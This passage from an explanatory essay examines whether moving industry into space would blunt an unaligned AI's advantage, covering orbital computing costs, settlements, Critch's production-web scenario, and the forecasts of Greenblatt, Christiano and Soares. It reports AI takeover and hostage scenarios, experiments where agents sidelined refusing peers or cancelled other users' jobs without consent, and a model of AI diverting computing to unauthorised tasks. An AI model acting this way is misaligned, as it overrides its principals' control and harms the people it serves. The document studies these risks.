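At a radiator temperature of 300 kelvin, the ideal area rises from 1.5 to 2.8 square kilometres. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but Forethought notes that modern chips automatically slow down at around 83 to 85 °C, and the radiator has to be cooler than the chip. It still expects cooling to account for only 2% to 5% of the total cost. The consultancy BCG, by contrast, considers cooling one of the main bottlenecks, although it says SpaceX's new 110-square-metre radiators suggest faster progress than it expected.

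Low orbit is also too close to the Earth to solve the heat problem completely. From 800 kilometres up, the Earth fills about a quarter of the sky, so a satellite that radiated evenly in all directions would send about a quarter of its heat back to the planet. Moving all industry into low orbit would therefore allow its heat output to double only about two more times before it endangered people. After that, industry would have to move farther away.

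### What it costs compared with the ground

The cost depends mainly on how much the satellites weigh and how cheaply rockets can lift them. Published estimates of the weight differ by a factor of six. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) uses Elon Musk's claim that one tonne of satellite could supply 100 kilowatts of computing. BCG's launch costs imply twice that weight for the same power, and Turyshev's estimate is higher still.

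| Estimate | Tonnes per gigawatt | Launch cost at $1,500 per kg | Launch cost at $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10,000 | $15 billion | $1 billion |
| BCG | 20,000 | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| Turyshev | 34,000–59,000 | $51–89 billion | $3.4–5.9 billion |

Forethought puts today's launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram. It calculates that SpaceX's Starship rocket could bring the price down to about $100 if each booster and each upper stage flew ten times. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. On its next flight, in November, it released 26 communications satellites, but the booster missed its planned return to the launch tower, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The tower caught the upper stage the next day, the first such catch, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). SpaceX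 has not yet flown any upper stage twice.

Forethought compared the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years. A data centre connected to the grid would cost $37.6 billion. One in orbit would cost $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, though the two cheaper cases also assume lighter hardware. The chips account for $25.6 billion in every case. Nobody could replace broken chips in orbit, so Forethought assumed a satellite would lose about 9% of its computing power each year.

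BCG estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground, and expects that ratio to fall to about 1.5 in a decade. The two studies differ mostly in their assumptions about rockets. BCG assumes that launch prices fall by two thirds, to about $500 per kilogram. In its most favourable case, where Starship works as planned and few satellites fail, computing in orbit costs about 10% more than on the ground.

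These figures give a rough idea of how much people would slow their industry's growth by moving it off the Earth. If every machine cost 50% more in orbit, an industry that built its own machines would grow about a third more slowly. An unaligned AI that stayed on the ground and started with 1% of industry would then need about 20 doublings to catch up, more than the Earth has room for. At today's prices, the extra cost would be higher and the AI would need only 10 or 11 doublings. Both estimates assume that orbital factories would have the same extra cost as orbital computers, which nobody has tested.

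Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and van Berkel concludes that links between satellites are too slow for orbital training to compete with training on the ground. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among satellites.

Moving industry into orbit could also damage the atmosphere. Satellites last about five years and then burn up, leaving fine particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C. At the weights in the table, replacing the full Starmind system every five years would mean burning up between 350,000 and 2 million tonnes a year. People could avoid this by building satellites to last longer or by recycling them in space, but no one does either on a large scale.

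### What a settlement would need from Earth

Estimates of the smallest workable settlement range from a few dozen people to a million or more, because researchers have asked different questions. Edgar Arguello and colleagues (2023) simulated a Mars mining colony that received supplies from Earth, and found that it could keep going if it started with 22 people. Jean-Marc Salotti (2020) asked how many people a Mars settlement would need to survive if deliveries stopped. He compared the hours settlers could work with the hours survival would take, and calculated a minimum of 110 people. His result depends on how much labour it takes to make everything locally, which nobody knows.

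Genetic health might require more people. Cameron Smith (2014) recommended about 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage lasting several generations, although stored embryos or sperm could lower that number. Musk has suggested that a city on Mars would need about a million people and at least a million tonnes of cargo to survive without Earth.

A million tonnes looks low. It is one tonne per person, while the International Space Station has about 60 tonnes for each member of a crew of seven. The settlers would have to make nearly all their buildings, air and food from local materials. Sending a million tonnes would cost $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output, at the $100 million per tonne that SpaceX has advertised for early cargo to Mars. At the price Musk set as a goal in 2017, it would cost $140 billion, which is less than the largest technology companies spend on data centres.

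At the space station's ratio, Salotti's 110 people would need about 6,600 tonnes. This would cost $660 billion at the advertised price and just under $1 billion at Musk's goal.

The settlers would depend on Earth longest for complex parts. Sydney Do and colleagues (2014) studied a plan to send four people to Mars every 26 months and calculated that after about 11 years, spare parts would make up 62% of the mass each delivery had to bring. Musk said in 2017 that full independence might take 40 to 100 years. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX would concentrate on the Moon first, where a self-growing city might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 on Mars. His companies have often missed such dates, and a self-growing city would still need a source of computer chips.

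No one knows whether people could raise children on the Moon or Mars. Astronauts have spent at most about three days on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth of the Earth's, and nobody has lived in Martian gravity, which is a little over a third of the Earth's.

A space settlement could not be used to evacuate everyone on Earth. If Starship, which burns methane, carried 100 passengers per flight, moving everyone into orbit would take about 80 million launches and use nearly 30 years of the world's natural gas production. A shelter on Earth would protect far more people for the same money, because even a ruined Earth would have normal gravity, plenty of water and an atmosphere that blocks radiation. A settlement would be useful mainly against events that could destroy every shelter on Earth.

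### Does space remove the advantage?

The argument that moving industry off the Earth removes an unaligned AI's advantage is that most matter and energy are elsewhere. The other planets together weigh nearly 450 times as much as the Earth, and nearly all the Sun's light misses it. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings, and only 13 of those could happen on the Earth. Nothing lives on the asteroids or the Moon, so an aligned AI would not have to limit its industry there to protect an ecosystem. It could copy an unaligned AI's methods and grow just as fast. Even when industry captured most of the Sun's light, it would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for the Earth.

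This is a strong argument about the growth lost through restraint, but it depends on how quickly industry can grow in space. In the earlier example of a hard limit, the AI's share of industry rose from 1% to 99% in about 13 doublings while human industry did not grow. If people had built their new factories in space and grown their industry as fast as the AI, its share would have stayed at 1%. If human industry had grown at three quarters of the AI's rate, the AI's share would have reached about 9% over the same period, and at half the AI's rate, about 50%.

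People would keep their influence in the first two cases, but could still lose the open air once the AI's own factories on Earth passed the habitat limit. Even if human industry had grown only half as fast as the AI's, it would be nearly ten times as large at that point. People could use that industry to stop the AI, but building factories in space would not by itself stop the AI.

An AI that already has a large industry in space might leave the Earth alone, as some people hope, because asteroids have minerals without rain, mud or strong gravity. Before that, it would need the Earth's mines, power stations and chip factories to build its first machines for space. Even afterwards, an indifferent AI could harvest both places, as Soares points out, unless someone makes the Earth difficult or risky to take.

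### The first party to leave

Once both sides are growing at the same rate in space, their shares stop changing, so space would preserve a lead gained on Earth. It could also magnify a head start. Philip Metzger and colleagues (2013) estimated that 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment on the Moon could grow into a self-supporting industry in about 20 years. Starship could carry that much in one flight, so an AI with 1% of the world's resources could afford to begin.

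People with 99 times as much to send as the AI could start up to 6.6 doublings later and still catch up. Depending on how long each doubling takes, that might be years or only months. They would lose this advantage if they sent no more than the AI did, or if the first arrivals stopped them from landing.

Few companies may be able to move industry or people off the Earth. Forethought considers Starship the only rocket on course to reach the necessary prices and puts its rivals about three to five years behind. SpaceX, which makes Starship, also owns xAI. An unaligned AI that gained control of a single dominant launch company could decide who reached space, however much other industry it controlled. This would be much harder if governments kept several independent launch systems.

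Industrial growth could also bring military power. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. If so, the larger side could stop the smaller one well before it caught up. This would help people if they began with 99% of output and acted early, but it would help the AI if it had already overtaken them.

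A weaker party might try to close space to everyone. Forethought warns that a reckless actor with few satellites of its own could release debris into a crowded orbit and destroy many data centres at once. At 500 kilometres most debris would fall back within years, but above 1,000 kilometres it could stay in orbit for centuries. A rocket leaving the Earth would cross the dangerous zone in minutes, so debris would threaten low-orbit computers much more than travel to the Moon. If people moved most of their computing into low orbit, they would give such an attacker a better target.

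### Hostages on Earth

Even if industry moved to the Moon, nearly everyone would still live on Earth, where an AI could threaten them with poison or heat. Lunar factories would not filter people's air or grow their food, but they would let aligned AI survive an attack and strike back. That could deter an AI that valued its own factories and future. An AI that expected to win before anyone could respond, or had little to lose, might make the threat anyway.

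A settlement off the Earth would make some threats less useful if the attacker couldn't reach it, because aligned AI would still have people to serve after a disaster on Earth. But the settlers would depend on thin walls and a few power plants, and one missile could kill them all. Several hidden settlements would be safer but would cost several times as much.

Like people with places in shelters, the settlers might refuse demands that people still on Earth would rather accept. People could reduce this conflict by agreeing on who may respond to a threat and by giving those on Earth a say over the machines in space. Such an agreement would be easiest to reach before anyone left.

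## Scenarios and expert estimates

Agreements about how to answer threats would help against an AI that bargains with people, but people could also lose their habitat to companies that threaten nobody. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch described how this could happen and called these companies the "production web".

### The production web

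The story begins with software that can manage a company's staff and find more profitable decisions. Companies that use it work faster and negotiate better deals, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they can operate without supplies from anyone else, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers with software and robots.

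People have little reason to object at first, because goods are very cheap and the former workers receive generous retirement packages. Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible in its own industry. Regulators cannot keep track of how the companies produce so much, and it is almost impossible to prove in court that such cheap goods harm consumers.

In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies and their banks. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules must follow or lose importance. By the time people agree that the companies are endangering them, the factories are well defended and supply many basic needs, so governments could shut them down only by starting a civil war. The companies no longer need people, and the supply of farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually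 runs out.

Critch told three versions of the scenario, which all end the same way but differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and in whether banks keep up by automating. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off. If he is right, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, because others would take its place. People would have to reduce the pressure to compete.

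The story's ending gets some of the physics wrong. A fast-growing industry would overheat the Earth long before it used up a dangerous share of the oxygen, although it could take over farmland early. In the story, the companies are beyond anyone's control before the land and water run out, so the damage kills people who have already lost power. Environmental restraint reduces people's influence only where countries with strict rules fall behind. Past environmental rules have driven away little industry, but if giving up fossil fuels halved the growth of an automated economy, strict countries would come under far more pressure.

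### Solar panels instead of farmland

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, told a similar story with dates. They wrote it for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and presented it as preventable.

In their story, humanoid robots become common from 2027. Many people befriend their robots, and some countries grant robots legal rights. In 2030 robots start joining the workforce as legal persons. They soon become the main producers and consumers of goods, and human voters become a minority. In more and more regions, farming earns less than covering the same land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. In some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't harm machines. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the others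 starve within a few years of the end of farming.

The scenario's dates already look too early. In it, robots make up about 2% of the humanlike figures in big cities. For a city of ten million, that would be about 200,000 robots, more than five times as many as manufacturers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. However, a later start would not change the causal argument.

Landowners indifferent to food would have a reason to replace crops with solar panels, but hungry people with money would bid up the price of food until farming was profitable again. The famine could therefore happen only if people had already lost their income. The robots in the story promise to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to their creators and supporters, but Critch and Tsimerman do not explain why people can no longer buy food with this money. Nor did Critch explain what happened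 to the retirement packages in the production web.

### Whether aligned companies would let people starve

In the comments on the production web, Christiano pressed Critch on this gap. He accepted that competition would push companies to automate, produce and reinvest as much as they could, but disputed that they would stop benefiting people. He argued that a company run by aligned AI would compete just as hard but use the proceeds for its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, he argued, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to supply factories with electricity. An aligned chief executive could also warn its board that the companies were collectively heading for disaster.

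Critch replied that competition would gradually weaken alignment. At first, an automated chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even though it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

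Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If a system preserved 99.99% of people's intentions at each step, almost none of them would remain after a million steps. That calculation assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them, which is why the abandoned meetings matter so much to his argument.

Christiano answered that an AI is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants. Both men think such systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether competition would force owners to accept them.

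Christiano thought the pressure would be weak. In his example, everyone else saves 99% of their income and one party saves 95%. He said that party's share would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share would fall by only about a third, which makes his case stronger.

But the example counts only what people consume, and protecting the climate might slow their growth much more. If one party grew half as fast as everyone else, its share would fall to about an eighth of what it was by the time the others had grown sixtyfold. Critch's worry is therefore more serious while clean power remains expensive.

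Carl Shulman disputed the step in which governments lose control. At the time, the United States produced more than $20 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in annual output and China more than $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest about a coming catastrophe, leaders would learn that their own lives were at stake. Few enough countries would be involved to make a bargain feasible. Shulman expected governments to act more as they have on nuclear weapons than as they have on climate change.

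Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures will gradually relax their control over AI until humanity dies out. He estimated at most about a 3% chance that a single power will take over the world. Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not. The American government's defence of the Southaven turbines suggests that a leading power will loosen its rules to stay ahead, but the harm there was far less than extinction.

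### Experiments with competing AI agents

Christiano asked how a company could become misaligned if every AI system in it was aligned. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found one way in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 business tasks to single AI agents and to simulated consultancies and software teams built from the same model. The simulated organizations met the business goals better than the single agents but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely.

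Shen and colleagues found that agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked wider ethical limits. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued without them. Agents working alone refused more often, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap between them and the teams. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way. Their results support Critch's view that a group can lose its alignment without anyone deciding to give it up, but competition was not the cause here because the teams had no rivals.

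Other experiments did include competition. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models can become misaligned when trained to win over customers, voters or social media users. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five AI-run firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. The agents failed to restrain their price-cutting, and some models were more likely than others to bankrupt their firms.

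Competition favours harmful behaviour only where it gives a competitor an advantage. The agents in *MemeEconomy* (2026) competed for points by posting content to online forums, which penalised them by removing some harmful posts. The three agents that posted the least harmful content took the top three places out of ten, and the two that posted the most finished last. But the penalties did not make the harmful agents behave better. A similar result in the production web would require governments that could still make harm unprofitable.

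*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether people do worse when each has their own AI agent. It compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The tests used five leading models and 77 situations in which several users together wanted more of a shared resource than was available. In one set, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In the others, programmers raced to get their code into a release, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranged a joint meal or trip.

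| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

These results are for two of Anthropic's Claude models. The first two rows give the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one. For meals and trips, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

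Many of the failures came from inaction or missed messages. As the computing teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. But GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same situation.

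The experiment supports the claim that a group can suffer even when each agent works for its own user. It did not test whether competition makes companies more ruthless over time, because nobody removed the losing agents or copied the winning ones. Remedies worked well in the experiment, where adding a lead agent improved the computing teams' results and stricter instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic to 95%. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have no leader, and the production web is such a system.

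Earlier experiments used simulated natural resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which AI agents share a resource such as a fishery. All but the most powerful models of the time failed to use it sustainably, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes how researchers also told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount.

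The problem persists in newer models. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents harmed themselves by drawing too much from a shared energy store.

In all these shared-resource tests, the agents or their users lose when the resource runs out. An agent that empties the fishery, for example, has nothing left to catch. The tests therefore model an ordinary tragedy of the commons rather than an AI that is indifferent to whether people can live. Unlike a fishing agent, such an AI would have no reason to stop when warned that the stock is shrinking.

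### Agents that the disaster spares

An older simulation comes closer to habitat asymmetry. Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, had 200 simple learning programs play in groups of six. Each program could contribute a tenth of its wealth to help prevent a disaster, and a group needed three contributions to succeed. If the group failed, each program risked losing 70% of what it had left. The average risk of this loss was 50%, but half of the programs faced a higher risk and the other half a lower one.

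As the gap in risk widened, groups prevented the disaster less often. The exposed agents contributed more, but not enough to make up for the others, who eventually stopped contributing. Success fell most steeply when half of the agents faced certain loss and the other half faced no risk. Even if every exposed agent had always contributed, about a third of the groups would have failed, because a random group of six often has fewer than three exposed agents.

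An agent with nothing to lose has no reason to fear that others will stop cooperating. Merhej and colleagues suggest contracts through which agents could pay one another to help. Their agents cared only about their own wealth and gained nothing when others lost theirs. If the agents had instead competed for shares, one that was safe from the disaster would have had a further reason not to pay, because others' losses would have increased its share.

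Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, built a similar asymmetry into an economic model. An AI agent divides a company's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that only the agent values. The more capacity such agents divert, the higher the probability q of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. The agent values useful work at m times the company's profit, where m = 1 − q + ρq and ρ is the fraction of income that survives the disaster. The disaster does not affect the agent's reward from the unauthorised task.

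If there is a 20% chance of losing half of all income, m is 0.9. Useful work is then worth 10% less to the agent, while the unauthorised task is worth as much as before. A higher risk can therefore lead to more diversion, which raises the risk further.

Market prices push the other way. When AI does less useful work, companies want fewer workers, so wages fall and further useful work becomes more profitable. The economy may settle at low or high diversion, depending on which effect is stronger. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates, which were only educated guesses, led to low diversion. If the economic model is right, markets restrain an AI less when its rewards survive a disaster that ruins its owners. Christiano's aligned companies would not have such rewards, because they would care about what happened to their owners.

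### Greenblatt's estimates

AI systems that had escaped human control might still spare people if they lost very little by doing so. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimated that sparing people would probably delay AI expansion by less than a month, assuming the systems had already seized nearly all power. He explained in the comments that AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, then move everyone into them and finish expanding. People might therefore survive even if AI destroyed the Earth's surface.

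Preserving the Earth would take longer, but Greenblatt thought the delay would be under three years and probably under one. The AI would still lose less than about a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, because those resources include distant galaxies, few of which move out of reach in a year.

Even so, he estimated that after an AI takeover, industrial expansion would have about a 15% chance of killing everyone and about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people. He thought it 85% likely that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because others, such as aliens it met later, would reward it for doing so. He gave a 15% to 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these figures imply roughly a 30% chance of disaster, which he lowered a little because AI might not want to expand quickly.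 After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AI that wanted to kill people, he expected about half of humanity to die and put the chance of extinction at about 25%.

Greenblatt described three exceptions in which a slight motive would fail:

- An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a serious loss. Such an AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and would be readier to make deals with people.
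- Several AI systems might be racing one another and unable to coordinate, so that any system that protected people would lose much of its share.
- An AI might never get around to it, just as human organisations often neglect cheap and minor goals.

Nate Soares questioned whether AI would want to keep people alive more than he questioned how many resources that would take. He replied that weak preferences about people would probably become distorted, and that keeping existing people alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy those preferences. For example, an AI that slightly valued human company might prefer to simulate more agreeable people. He was also sceptical that AI would keep copies of people to sell to aliens, and he thought most versions of that plan would involve something most people would call death. He agreed with Greenblatt that a superintelligence outside human control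 would permanently ruin the future, and that people could at best expect to live like zoo animals.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared asking an AI that had enclosed the Sun to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford to give the money but will not do so.

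One of Greenblatt's readers added that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy, and that an AI could want that galaxy more than it wanted people to live. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on people, however large that fraction was in absolute terms. The main dispute is whether AI would care about people in this way.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He still put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover at around 50%, partly because AI systems might fight or fail to coordinate.

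### A small delay in a close race

Greenblatt's figure of one billionth compares what an AI would get after a delay with what it would get if it expanded at once. In a race, the AI also has to consider how far it would fall behind its rivals. Suppose ten equal AI systems double their industry every year, and one of them pauses to protect people. A one-month pause reduces its share of total industry from 10% to 9.5%, a one-year pause to 5.3%, and a three-year pause to 1.4%.

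If the shares stay the same once industry spreads into space, the system that paused for a year ends up with about half the resources it would otherwise have had. If industry doubled every month, a one-month pause would cause the same loss. An AI that would gladly give up a billionth of its resources to save people might not give up half.

If all ten systems paused for the same time, their shares would not change, and each would lose only the billionth. Systems that cared even slightly about people would therefore want an agreement to pause. But each would have a reason to break it, because a system that kept growing while the others paused for one doubling would increase its share from 10% to 18%.

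A single pause would barely set back people who still held 99% of industry, but having to stop growing at the habitat limit would set them back more. Greenblatt's figures apply after people have lost, when they could only hope that the AI systems agreed to spare them.

### Using scenarios and personal probabilities

A scenario can answer someone who thinks no path to disaster exists. In the production web scenario, people die although nobody wants them to. Writing out a scenario can also reveal a missing step, such as how people lose their claims on what the machines earn.

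A scenario cannot show how likely the disaster is, and its detail can mislead, because each added event makes the story more vivid but less probable. If a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 26% chance. Critch would answer that many stories lead to the same end. This strengthens his case only if those stories avoid the doubtful steps. His three versions differ in whose jobs disappear first, but all three depend on companies no longer serving people and governments failing to intervene.

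Personal probability estimates depend on guesses that nobody can yet check. Greenblatt put the chance that AI would have even a slight motive to spare people at 85%. One reader followed his reasoning but put it at no more than 10% to 15%. If Greenblatt's other figures stay the same, this change raises the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people from about 25% to about 90%. Greenblatt called his notes speculative and "pretty low-effort".

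Greenblatt's 15% estimate for extinction is also conditional on a takeover. Someone who accepts it and gives a takeover a 10% chance would put the chance of both at 1.5%. The estimate doesn't measure how often habitat asymmetry would decide a contest, because the contest is already over in his scenario. His figures are more useful for showing where people disagree. He and Soares differ mainly about motives, so better estimates of what shelters cost would not settle their dispute.

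*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI risk with indicators from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Researchers could also measure signs of a production web, such as the share of automated companies' sales that goes to other automated companies, how often boards overrule their AI systems, and how much farmland solar panels replace. These signs would not prove that Critch's story was coming true, but they could warn governments while it was still possible to shut the factories down.
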